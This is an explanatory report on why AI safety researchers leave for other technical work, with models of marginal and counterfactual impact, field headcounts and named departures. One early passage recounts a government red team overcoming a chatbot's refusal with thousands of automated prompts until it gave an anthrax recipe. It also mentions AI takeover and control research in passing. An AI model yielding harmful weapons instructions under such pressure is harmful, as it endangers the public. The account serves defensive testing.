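# Leaving AI safety research for other technical work: how researchers judge their marginal impact, why they switch, and what it does to the field

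## What it means to leave AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work meant to prevent AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Around 2015, a few dozen people did it. By 2025, several hundred did it full time, and some have since left for health technology, genomics, tools that help people coordinate, commercial AI or ordinary software. Researchers often leave because they believe another year of safety research would contribute less than a year spent on something else. Others have the same doubts but stay, and some leave and later return.

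### The work and who pays for it

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers research on getting AI systems to follow instructions, giving them acceptable values, limiting what they can do, and getting useful work out of systems that might be trying to subvert their operators. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever the effect on safety.

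Some AI safety researchers attack AI systems to find their weak points. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems for serious risks, has a "red team" that does this to chatbots. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team reports such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses.

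Other researchers rarely work on commercial products. Resolution, a nonprofit started in 2026, seeks mathematical results about how AI systems learn. One kind is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs long enough on enough data. Resolution hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training practice as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't aim to prove one for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, and nobody has done so.

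Companies, nonprofits, universities, governments and grantmakers all pay AI safety researchers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI systems, run their own safety teams, and these teams have the best access to the newest models. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which specialises in controlling untrusted systems, and METR, which specialises in measuring what systems can do. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The UK's AISI, with roughly 100 employees, is one of the largest government institutes in the field. Grants support researchers without such employers, as well as many who have them. AISI funds outside alignment research through a grant programme totalling £27 million, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known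 until recently as Open Philanthropy.

Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They compared careers by expected impact, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then added up. AI safety looked very good by this measure because the stakes might be enormous and the problem was neglected, meaning that few people and little money went to it relative to its importance. One more capable person might therefore matter a great deal, even if that person was unlikely to make the difference. People who chose the field based on this estimate may reconsider when the estimate changes, and it can change simply because the field grows and each newcomer may add less.

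### Marginal, average and counterfactual impact

If ten volunteers at a charity kitchen serve 200 dinners a night, their average impact is 20 dinners each. When an eleventh volunteer, Anna, joins, the total rises only to 206 because there is just one stove. Her marginal impact, the difference that one additional person makes, is 6 dinners. If V(n) is what n people achieve together, the average impact is V(n)/n and the marginal impact of the last person to join is V(n) − V(n−1).

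Now suppose the kitchen has a waiting list. If Anna had stayed at home, the next person on the list would have taken her place and the total would have been 205. Compared with this alternative, called the counterfactual, Anna's presence brought one extra dinner. Economists and career advisers use the term replaceability for how far someone else would do the same work if she weren't there. The counterfactual also includes what Anna would have done with her evening. If she would have taught a child to read, the reading lesson should be compared with one dinner, not 20, plus whatever good the person left on the waiting list does elsewhere.

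A person's marginal impact can also be far above the average. Someone who installs a second stove in a restaurant might add a hundred dinners in a week without serving any. Research has many such cases, since one person may start a line of work that dozens of others take up. A researcher therefore can't learn much about the value of their own next year in a field from how well or badly it has done per person.

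### What counts as leaving

News reports are a poor guide to what it means to leave AI safety research, because they count resignations. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (February 2026) covered at least four departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It acknowledged that their reasons varied but presented them as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. CNN (2026) reported the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, alongside those of two xAI co-founders. But a co-founder of an AI company may never have done safety research, and CNN noted that Sharma didn't say why he was leaving.

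The same thing happened in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had come from OpenAI, left Anthropic after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concentrated on the equity he gave up by leaving so early, and Fortune (2026) on his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. These details show why a person left a company, but whether the person also left AI safety research depends on the next job, which they may not have yet when the story runs.

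Four different moves can all look like the same departure.

A change of employer is what people most often mistake for leaving the field, and Geoffrey Irving's is the clearest recent case. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined AISI, where he became chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving AISI. His account, *Reflections on AISI*, gives family reasons and a return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and says that he would stay on as an adviser. It also says that his reasons for joining still held, including that technical safety research was moving too slowly. He left to start an alignment nonprofit, which launched in June under the name Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026) and later became Resolution.

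By the usual signs this was a major exit, since a government institute lost its chief scientist and several of its alignment researchers. They joined forces with Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, and planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they thought company safety research had settled on too few approaches, and partly because, if alignment turned out to be very hard, they could say so more loudly from outside.

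So the field lost nobody, and it may have gained some research time. By the end of his stay at AISI, Irving was spending about 20% of his time on alignment and 80% on advising the institute's other teams. His next job was to be about alignment, though running an organisation of that size will surely take up some of that time. But Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may make them scarcer for everyone else.

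A researcher can also stay with the same employer but change research direction, meaning a sustained line of work with its own methods and its own account of how it would help. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, published poor results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team gave the tool lower priority but continued to work on interpretability, as shown by the papers Arb Research lists for that year. This was a real break for anyone who had spent two years on sparse autoencoders, even though almost nothing had changed from the outside.

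It is harder to say whether someone who moves to policy has left AI safety research. At AISI, Tom Reed worked mostly on testing AI models before their release. He then worked at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and now hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers. He has left technical research but still works on AI safety. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in 2023, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise government, because he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take". There was much more room for independent research than he had supposed, and he ended up doing research alongside policy advice. Since it is hard to judge such cases from a job title, it is better to ask what the person works on in an ordinary week.

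The remaining kind of move is to other technical work, where the researcher keeps using technical skills but no longer aims them at preventing harm from AI. This is leaving AI safety research in the full sense, and it need not involve a resignation. A safety researcher at an AI company who transfers to a team that makes the next model more capable has left the field, though the transfer won't be reported in the news. People also move in the other direction. Daniel Murfet, one of Irving's co-founders, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

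### How many people do the work

About 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time worker, or two half-time ones.) Including non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, the totals were about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

These estimates come from lists of organisations and are rougher than they look. The technical list for 2025 has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active. Its compiler found them with web searches and an AI research tool, checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an informed guess at the number of people to count for each. The list counts 50 people at AISI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Several entries are one person.

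The growth rate is less certain than the totals. A curve fitted to the 2025 list gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff, but it assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it opened, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and the growth too slow. The 2025 list also covers more organisations than the earlier one, so some of the doubling between 2022 and 2025 may come from better searching rather than growth.

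A larger problem is that the method counts people at organisations known for AI safety. It largely misses academics who work on safety without using the label, engineers who spend part of their week on it, and many Chinese institutes. When insiders have checked entries, the numbers have tended to be too low. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, is listed with 10 people but has perhaps 18. Each earlier version of the count also had to be revised upward. If that pattern holds, the true technical figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher, between 900 and 1,200. Some errors inflate the count, mostly on the non-technical side, where the list includes research centres whose staff largely study other questions about AI.

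The closest thing to a new count for 2026 covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. For the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) had the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at the four companies. Glass.ai found 373 people out of more than 11,000, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said this was too low but declined to give a better number.

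Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times the figure in the 2025 list. Hiring may explain part of the gap, but the definitions clearly differ. Glass.ai included people who secure systems against attack, people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even outsiders who report bugs for a reward. A still broader definition could include the more than 500 full-time equivalents who, Arb Research estimates, work "in some sense" on adjusting models after training so that they behave better. Companies also do this work to make a product that people want to use, so whether those engineers are safety researchers is a matter of judgment, and the companies have declined to clarify.

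Published papers suggest an even larger group. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of AI safety papers accepted at the conferences it covered rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of the researchers writing them seem to work outside the listed organisations. Of 954 safety papers from two of the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a confirmed tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The figure of 600 is best read as the size of the dedicated core, the people whose move to other work would count as leaving the field. The number who could take over a given piece of their work may be much larger, or close to zero for an unusual speciality.

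## Estimating what one more researcher adds

A researcher thinking of leaving needs a rough idea of how much the outcome depends on their next few years of work. They usually start with the chance of an AI catastrophe and how much research could reduce it. They then consider how much one more person adds to a field of the present size, how much of that a successor would do anyway, and whether the work might make things worse. This gives them an estimate of what would be lost if they left, which they can compare with the value of the next job.

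These quantities are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the estimate proportionally. The chance of catastrophe alone can change it more than sixtyfold, depending on which forecast is used. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) lists several. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Experts gave 3%, and the median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% in 2022. The forecasts define the outcome somewhat differently, but most of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely it is.

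Research can remove only some of this risk. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), guesses there is a 20–30% chance that today's methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before systems broadly surpass humans. He also thinks AI systems might take over because developers badly applied methods that could have worked, a risk that better methods do little to reduce.

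Some developers won't use what researchers find. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin suggested that the most reckless company might decide the outcome, whatever the careful ones do. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, replied that companies can copy safety measures once someone has made them cheap. If the safer AI systems hold most of the world's resources, he expects them to contain the others, though he doesn't think this is guaranteed. Anyone who finds Wiblin's scenario more likely should lower their estimate of what all technical safety research adds, including their own.

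### The logarithmic model

Most estimates assume diminishing returns, the tendency of each added researcher to contribute less than the one before, since people usually do the most promising work first. A common formula is

V(N) = k ln N

where V is the reduction in risk that N researchers achieve together, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant for how far the problem yields to effort. One more researcher then adds about k/N. Doubling the field adds k ln 2, whether it grows from 50 people to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

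Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived this from sheer ignorance about how hard a problem is. Suppose that researchers will solve it once they have put in D years of work, and not before, but that nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. A simple way to express such ignorance is to treat every doubling of D as equally likely, from the lowest plausible value, x, to the highest, y. The chance of success by the time researchers have put in z years is then

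ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a problem will take between x = 100 and y = 1 million researcher-years to solve, and each doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to bring success. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Before any work begins, the chance that the researcher-year after the first z will solve the problem is about 1/(z ln(y/x)). If the first z years fail, that chance rises to about 1/(z ln(y/z)), because the failure rules out the easier possibilities and makes the rest more likely. After 4,000 researcher-years without success, the next one has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of solving the problem.

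In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that the output of a whole research field, with its many problems, should also grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it. His evidence is that output often grows linearly while resources grow exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. New drug approvals in the United States have followed much the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason. The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* similarly found that doubling computer-chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

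All this evidence comes from fields with countable output, but nobody can count the catastrophes that AI safety research has prevented, so any value of k for this field is a guess.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 600 researchers together cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that each doubling of the field cuts it by another 0.5 points. The reduction then grows as k ln n, where n is the number of researchers, so k ln 2 = 0.5 and k is about 0.72. The marginal researcher adds about 0.72/600, or 0.0012 points. The average researcher accounts for 2/600, or 0.0033 points, nearly three times as much.

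When the field had 300 people, the marginal figure was 0.0024. Someone who joined then and hasn't recalculated since now overestimates their marginal impact by a factor of two, even if they were right about everything else.

If a successor would be 80% as productive, the field loses a fifth of the marginal figure when a researcher leaves. That is 0.00024 percentage points, or 2.4 chances in a million, before counting what the successor gives up to take the job. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is about 19,000 lives. A small marginal impact is therefore a weak reason to leave unless the alternative is better or the researcher thinks the invented figure of 0.5 points is far too high.

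The formula needs one more term to match the example. With k at 0.72, k ln 600 is 4.6 points rather than 2, so the formula should be V(N) = k ln N − 2.6. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the marginal figure. But the curve now falls to zero at about 37 people, and below that its values are negative, which would mean that researchers make catastrophe more likely. The formula therefore can't describe the field's first years.

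In the example, N is the number of people, but Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total work done so far. If the field has put in 4,000 researcher-years and each doubling of that total is worth 0.5 points, one more year by one person adds 0.00018 points. On this reading, the value of a year keeps falling even if the number of researchers stops growing, because the total keeps rising.

### Where the logarithm fails

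Returns may fall more slowly than a logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields. AI safety research may still be young enough for the square root to apply. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Coefficient Giving treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve. Under that model, marginal value falls by about 23% with each doubling of spending, instead of by half.

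For the invented field, with the total fixed at 2 points for 600 researchers, these curves give the following marginal values in percentage points.

| Curve | Marginal value at 300 researchers | Marginal value at 600 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (no diminishing returns) | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| The curve used for GiveWell | 0.0027 | 0.0021 |
| Square root | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |
| Logarithm, 0.5 points per doubling | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |

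The choice of curve changes the current estimate by less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. The choice matters more for someone who joined when the field was half its current size and wants to know how much their marginal impact has fallen since.

All four curves are smooth, but research progress often comes in steps. A project that needs ten people achieves little with nine, so the tenth adds far more than k/N and the ninth far less. If one of the ten leaves and the team can't replace them, the whole project is lost. Karnofsky gives an example from computer security. Suppose ten companies have equally capable models and three of them make theirs impossible to steal. This helps little, because a thief can go to one of the other seven. But if three of the ten protect their models against sabotage, the world has three AI systems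 it can rely on, and each further company adds another.

Some people think all of AI safety has such a threshold. They expect effort to make almost no difference until it passes a critical level, after which the chance of success rises sharply. Karnofsky calls this view the "logistic success curve", but he doesn't hold it and says he has tried and failed to understand it. On this view, an extra researcher adds almost nothing if the field is far below the threshold and a great deal if it is close, and knowing the size of the field isn't enough to determine which is the case.

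Researchers' output also varies widely around the average. Hazem cites figures for Norwegian universities, where about 20% of tenured staff produced half of all output and the less productive half produced about 15%. Per person, that is 2.5 times the average for the top group and 0.3 times for the bottom half. If the same held in the example, the marginal figure would run from 0.0004 to 0.003 points. Publications are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and differences in researchers' effect on safety could be larger. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* adds that returns can be worse than logarithmic if lines of inquiry vary enormously in promise and people can tell roughly which are best, because whoever follows the best line makes most of the possible gains and later arrivals share the rest.

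A newcomer knows little about where they will fall in this range, so the average is a fair guess. Someone who has worked in the field for five years knows much more and should use that knowledge, even though their record is noisy and it may take years to show that an idea was good.

Finally, a field can make itself more productive. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys ways to measure this with an equation from the economics of growth:

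(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the state of a technology, I is research effort, and the left-hand side is A's proportional growth rate. The exponent λ determines the returns to effort at a given moment. At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β determines whether each advance makes later ones harder to find (positive β) or easier (negative β). With a positive β and λ = 1, the equation again gives a logarithm, and every doubling of total past effort raises ln A by about the same amount. The evidence on chips and other industries fits a positive β.

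AI safety could differ if its researchers build tools that do much of the later research, because someone who speeds up everyone's later work contributes more than k/N. But the same tools might soon do the researcher's own job, which would make their work more valuable over the next two years and less valuable over the following ten.

### A spreadsheet for the value of a safety career

In 2022 Jordan Taylor posted a spreadsheet on the Effective Altruism Forum for estimating the value of a career in AI safety under different assumptions. Taylor was a PhD student who wrote algorithms for simulating quantum systems and was considering moving into the field. The spreadsheet combined the chance that human-level AI arrives, the chance that it is misaligned, the chance that safety researchers avert disaster, and the number of people who might live in the future. It then divided the result among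 the researchers expected to work on the problem.

Taylor concluded that a person would need a rather specific set of confident beliefs to find a career in AI safety unimportant. This is mostly because of the number of future people. When trillions of lives depend on the outcome, even a tiny chance of changing it has enormous expected value. The same is true of preventing engineered pandemics, or of any other work aimed at human survival, and Taylor didn't compare these careers. The result is therefore little help to someone choosing between AI safety and another job with the same stakes.

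One reader objected that dividing by the number of researchers gives their average impact, not the impact of adding one more. In the case they were discussing, the field had a 10% chance of averting disaster, and Taylor had divided this equally among the researchers. But 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, so the last person to join adds less than an equal share. The reader suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by perhaps 5–10% of its current level, and expected this to give similar but somewhat smaller estimates.

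Taylor accepted the point and added a correction. Users estimate how much worse the field would do at half its size, and the spreadsheet fits an exponentially declining curve to their answer. In the invented field above, 300 researchers achieve three quarters of what 600 do. An exponential curve fitted to this gives a marginal value of about 0.0009 points, compared with 0.0012 for the logarithm and 0.0033 for the average. The objection was right and reduces the estimate to about a third, but the calculation includes trillions of lives, so a reduction of that size couldn't overturn Taylor's conclusion.

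Hazem built a successor in 2026 that starts from marginal impact. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, Hazem wanted to know how much money a person would have to give to GiveWell's recommended charities, which save a life for about $4,000, to do as much good as a safety researcher. The main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of research effort
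- 3.6 working years before AI takes over the job, worth 1.7 years of an average researcher because beginners produce less, out of about 15,000 for the whole field
- a 30% share of the person's work that nobody else would have done
- 90 billion people at stake, nearly all of them not yet born

The estimate was $5.1 million in donations a year. It is based on a change in risk of only a few chances in 100 million, so it depends heavily on counting 90 billion people. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive would reduce it to about $450,000 a year.

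A month later, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, not the 0.75% Hazem had attributed to it. Hazem had used an AI model to look for sources, couldn't say where the 0.75% came from, and warned that other numbers might be wrong too. Using 25% would multiply the result by about 33, to roughly $170 million a year. Separately, lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% should reduce the original result in proportion, to about $3 million, but Hazem gives $1 million.

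The dollar figures are best ignored, but the exercise does show which inputs matter. Hazem was least sure of the effect of a doubling, which nobody has measured. For this career decision, Hazem used a default of 5%, a guess that the reader who corrected Taylor had made in a forum comment four years earlier to illustrate a point about averages.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Experienced researchers can estimate the value of a specific project instead of a typical career. In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and published his reasons, with numbers. ARC hopes to find "mechanistic explanations" of neural networks, which explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal workings. It would use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then to train models in ways that prevent bad behaviour.

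Christiano describes this as two bets. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through ordinary training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Including some smaller ways in which the work might help, he estimates that ARC's next few years will cut the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms. If the risk is 20%, for example, it would fall to 19.6%.

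A 10% chance of success yields a 2% cut in risk only if the value of success and the difference ARC makes to it multiply to about 20%. For example, success might halve the risk, with a 40% chance that nobody would have managed it in time without ARC. Christiano doesn't publish his own numbers for these two factors, so the ones here are invented. Halving either would halve the estimate, as would halving the 10%.

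The estimate also depends on why AI might go wrong. ARC's work is a backup plan, worth most if existing methods fail. Christiano acknowledges that developers may instead fail to use workable methods properly, and counts this among the main arguments against a project like ARC. A critic who replied to him argued that no alignment technique now in use has any real prospect of working on much more capable systems. If the critic is right, new methods are needed more than Christiano assumes, and ARC's work is worth more.

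A gain of 0.4 points from one small organisation is very large by the standards of the worked example, almost as much as the field gained by growing from 300 people to 600. Christiano would not find this absurd, since he calls the project a gamble that few other options can match. Most gambles of this kind fail. The estimate also comes from someone who has decided to lead the project, and no outsider has checked it.

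The 0.4-point estimate is also for ARC as a whole, and dividing it by ARC's headcount would repeat Taylor's mistake. Christiano's return adds the difference between ARC with him and ARC without him. Jacob Hilton remains as vice-president of research, so the agenda would presumably have continued without Christiano. If Christiano's return raises the chance of success from 9% to 10%, he accounts for about a tenth of the 0.4 points, or 0.04 points, which is still more than 30 times the marginal figure in the example.

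He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe "in the very near term", and that AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. ARC's 10% depends on succeeding before that automation makes its researchers obsolete. Joining the board is therefore partly a hedge, since oversight of a leading company may matter even if ARC doesn't succeed in time.

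### Would someone else do the work?

In the worked example, a successor who was 80% as productive reduced the loss from a departure to a fifth of the marginal figure, assuming the successor came from outside the field. More generally, if p is the chance that a departure brings a new person into the field and q is that person's productivity as a fraction of the leaver's, the expected loss is 1 − pq times the marginal figure. With q at 0.8, that is 20% of the marginal figure if p is 1 and 60% if p is 0.5.

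The dispute over replaceability is largely about p, which depends on whether the field is short of money or of capable people. If it is short of money, capable people are waiting for every post, and one of them soon fills any vacancy. If it is short of capable people, the employer will probably hire from another safety group, which then has a vacancy to fill. Within a year, every post in this chain except the last might be filled again, but the field would still have one fewer researcher.

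Taylor thought replaceability was a much smaller worry in alignment than in most fields because alignment had so much room to grow. But he expected it to become a bigger worry if money ever became the main constraint. Hazem's 30% estimate implies the opposite, that someone else would otherwise do 70% of a newcomer's work. Hazem called the estimate a judgment call and doubted anyone could ever measure the true figure.

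Hazem's only evidence comes from MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Applications to it grow about 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing research grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable. It seems at least as likely that they are becoming easier to replace, since more people are ready to take any given junior post. For senior researchers, the same figures could indicate a shortage, if applicants are waiting because too few people can supervise them. Resolution's worry that its own hiring will make experienced researchers scarcer elsewhere is consistent with this.

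Marginal impact therefore probably differs between people in the same office. A junior engineer who runs standard tests may have a successor within weeks, with p near 1 and q near 0.8. Somebody who founded a research direction and supervises six people may have no successor. Their departure could also end the work of those six, and the field would then lose more than the founder's own marginal contribution.

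A successor may differ from the researcher they replace in concern about safety as well as in output. In a forum discussion of whether staff at AI companies should quit, one participant argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable but would care far less about the danger, so someone who cares should stay and be ready to press for a pause at a critical moment. An opponent answered that researchers who strike or resign together attract press attention and put pressure on the company, an effect that one person's output doesn't measure. Neither had evidence on how often staff have changed a company's decisions by staying or by acting together. The first argument also applies to safety teams, where a successor might write just as many papers but be slower to report an unwelcome result.

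### Does the work help or harm?

Both spreadsheets assume that safety research reduces risk. Michael Dickens commented that the biggest thing missing from Hazem's is the possibility of net harm. He believes that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote that the whole difficulty is making the impact positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm, because it takes attention from better work and encourages false hope.

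Hazem proposed fixing the model by giving safety research a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance of raising it by as much. Each doubling would then cut the risk by 8% on average, so the result would hardly change. Another commenter pointed to a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, whose default settings for a small alignment project are less favourable. They give a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good, which works out to about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of harming. Dickens doubted that better inputs would settle the question. He advised that nobody should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why past work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. The same test seems fair for researchers deciding whether to stay.

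In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether a person could be 60% confident that a project does good, or whether it was more like 51/49. Karnofsky said that it was worse than 51/49, and that the more one learns, the closer the figure comes to "50+ε%", or just above half. The best-known figure for this kind of doubt, a 49% chance that Karnofsky is making things worse, is someone else's paraphrase and slightly more optimistic than his answer.

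It also leaves out the timescale. Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. For effects over a few decades, he agreed that 60/40 was more reasonable. He said malaria bednets would also come out close to 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations. He still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, though by a smaller margin than many of his colleagues believe.

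His reasons are specific. A method for detecting deception in AI might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, make a company confident enough to release a system it should have held back, or help a small group seize power with an AI that reliably obeys them. Researchers can ask how likely each outcome is for their own project, and some projects will carry much less risk than others.

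Work that is almost as likely to do harm as good has a much smaller expected impact than work that is certain to help. If the help and harm would be equally large, a 60% chance of helping leaves 20% of the impact, and a 51% chance leaves 2%. This discount applies only to estimates that assume the work helps. The worked example's figure of 0.5 points per doubling already averages over good and bad outcomes, so discounting it again would count the same doubt twice.

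Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all AI safety work would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If 600 people each had an independent 51% chance of doing a unit of good and a 49% chance of doing a unit of harm, the field would have about a two-in-three chance of doing more good than harm. But if they all shared one mistaken assumption, the field would be no more likely to do good than a single researcher. People in AI safety read the same forums and often work for the same few employers, so the real odds are probably somewhere in between.

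Jesse Clifton had deeper doubts, and he changed jobs because of them. He was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, including suffering that AI systems might cause. He had spent six years believing that this was the most important work in the world. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that over the previous year or so he had become convinced that "we are clueless" about whether work to reduce s-risks increases or decreases expected suffering. He therefore thought it made no sense for him to lead the organisation.

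Karnofsky thinks the odds are slightly in his favour, which is enough for him to stay. Clifton thinks there is no good basis for saying which way they lean, which is different from thinking they are even. The centre's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who succeeded Clifton, wrote that they took the arguments seriously and still believed in the mission.

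Clifton's resignation was also only a partial break. He stayed on part-time to help with the handover and spent the rest of his time at Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, leading its animal welfare grants and helping with its AI grants. He thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile on his values, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same problem. A researcher who can't tell whether staying helps or harms also can't tell whether leaving does. This cluelessness removes a reason to stay but doesn't favour any particular alternative, so Clifton needed other reasons to choose animal welfare.

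## Deciding whether a research direction has failed

Clifton had doubts about everything his organisation did, but more often a researcher doubts a single research direction. After two years of thin results, for example, the approach may be wrong or just slow. If the direction is wrong, the researcher can take up another one within AI safety. If the team did the work badly, perhaps someone else should continue it. Leaving the field makes more sense if the evidence counts against the field as a whole.

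### Stopping rules

Before starting a project, it helps to write down a prediction, a date, a simple method to beat, and a result that would end the work. Suppose Maya is building a tool that detects a chatbot's lies from its internal activity. She predicts that by June it will catch 80% of the lies in conversations unlike those she trained it on. The simple method is a second chatbot that only reads the conversation. If that does as well as her tool, she will stop, even if her tool reaches 80%.

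If Maya hadn't set the date, she could always say that the tool needs more time. Without the simple method for comparison, she might celebrate the tool catching 80% when reading the transcript catches 85%. If she waits for the results before deciding what counts as failure, she will probably find a reason not to call them a failure.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a rule for deciding when to drop exploratory projects. The company's interpretability team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and to drop it if not. During that time researchers can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should ask what they have found. At the end they look for an objective task on which their insight makes a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may set only one further time limit.

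Two weeks is enough to judge a research direction when an experiment takes an afternoon, but judging a new theory takes longer. Christiano, for example, expects to learn within 6 to 12 months whether his approach at ARC is failing.

### What a missed milestone tells you

In this invented example, a research direction has a 10% chance of success. Within a year, 90% of directions that will eventually succeed reach a certain milestone, but so do 20% of those that will eventually fail.

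Imagine 1,000 such directions. Of the 100 that will succeed, 90 reach the milestone, as do 180 of the 900 that will fail. A direction that reaches it therefore has a 90 in 270 chance of success, or about 33%. Among the 730 that miss it, only 10 will succeed, which is about 1.4%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

P(success | milestone) = P(milestone | success) × P(success) / P(milestone)

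The milestone is informative because it is common among successes and fairly rare among failures. Other milestones are much less informative, as the table shows for the same 10% starting chance.

| Milestone within a year | Share of successes that reach it | Share of failures that reach it | Chance of success if reached | Chance of success if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
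| Slow to appear | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Easy to reach | 95% | 85% | 11% | 3.6% |

The middle row shows a slow start. Most successful directions of this kind also have nothing to show after a year, so a blank year lowers the chance of success only from 10% to 8%. Three blank years would lower it to about 5%, if each year is an independent test. In the bottom row, reaching the milestone is almost no evidence that the direction will succeed. Getting a paper accepted may be such a milestone, since plenty of directions that lead nowhere produce papers.

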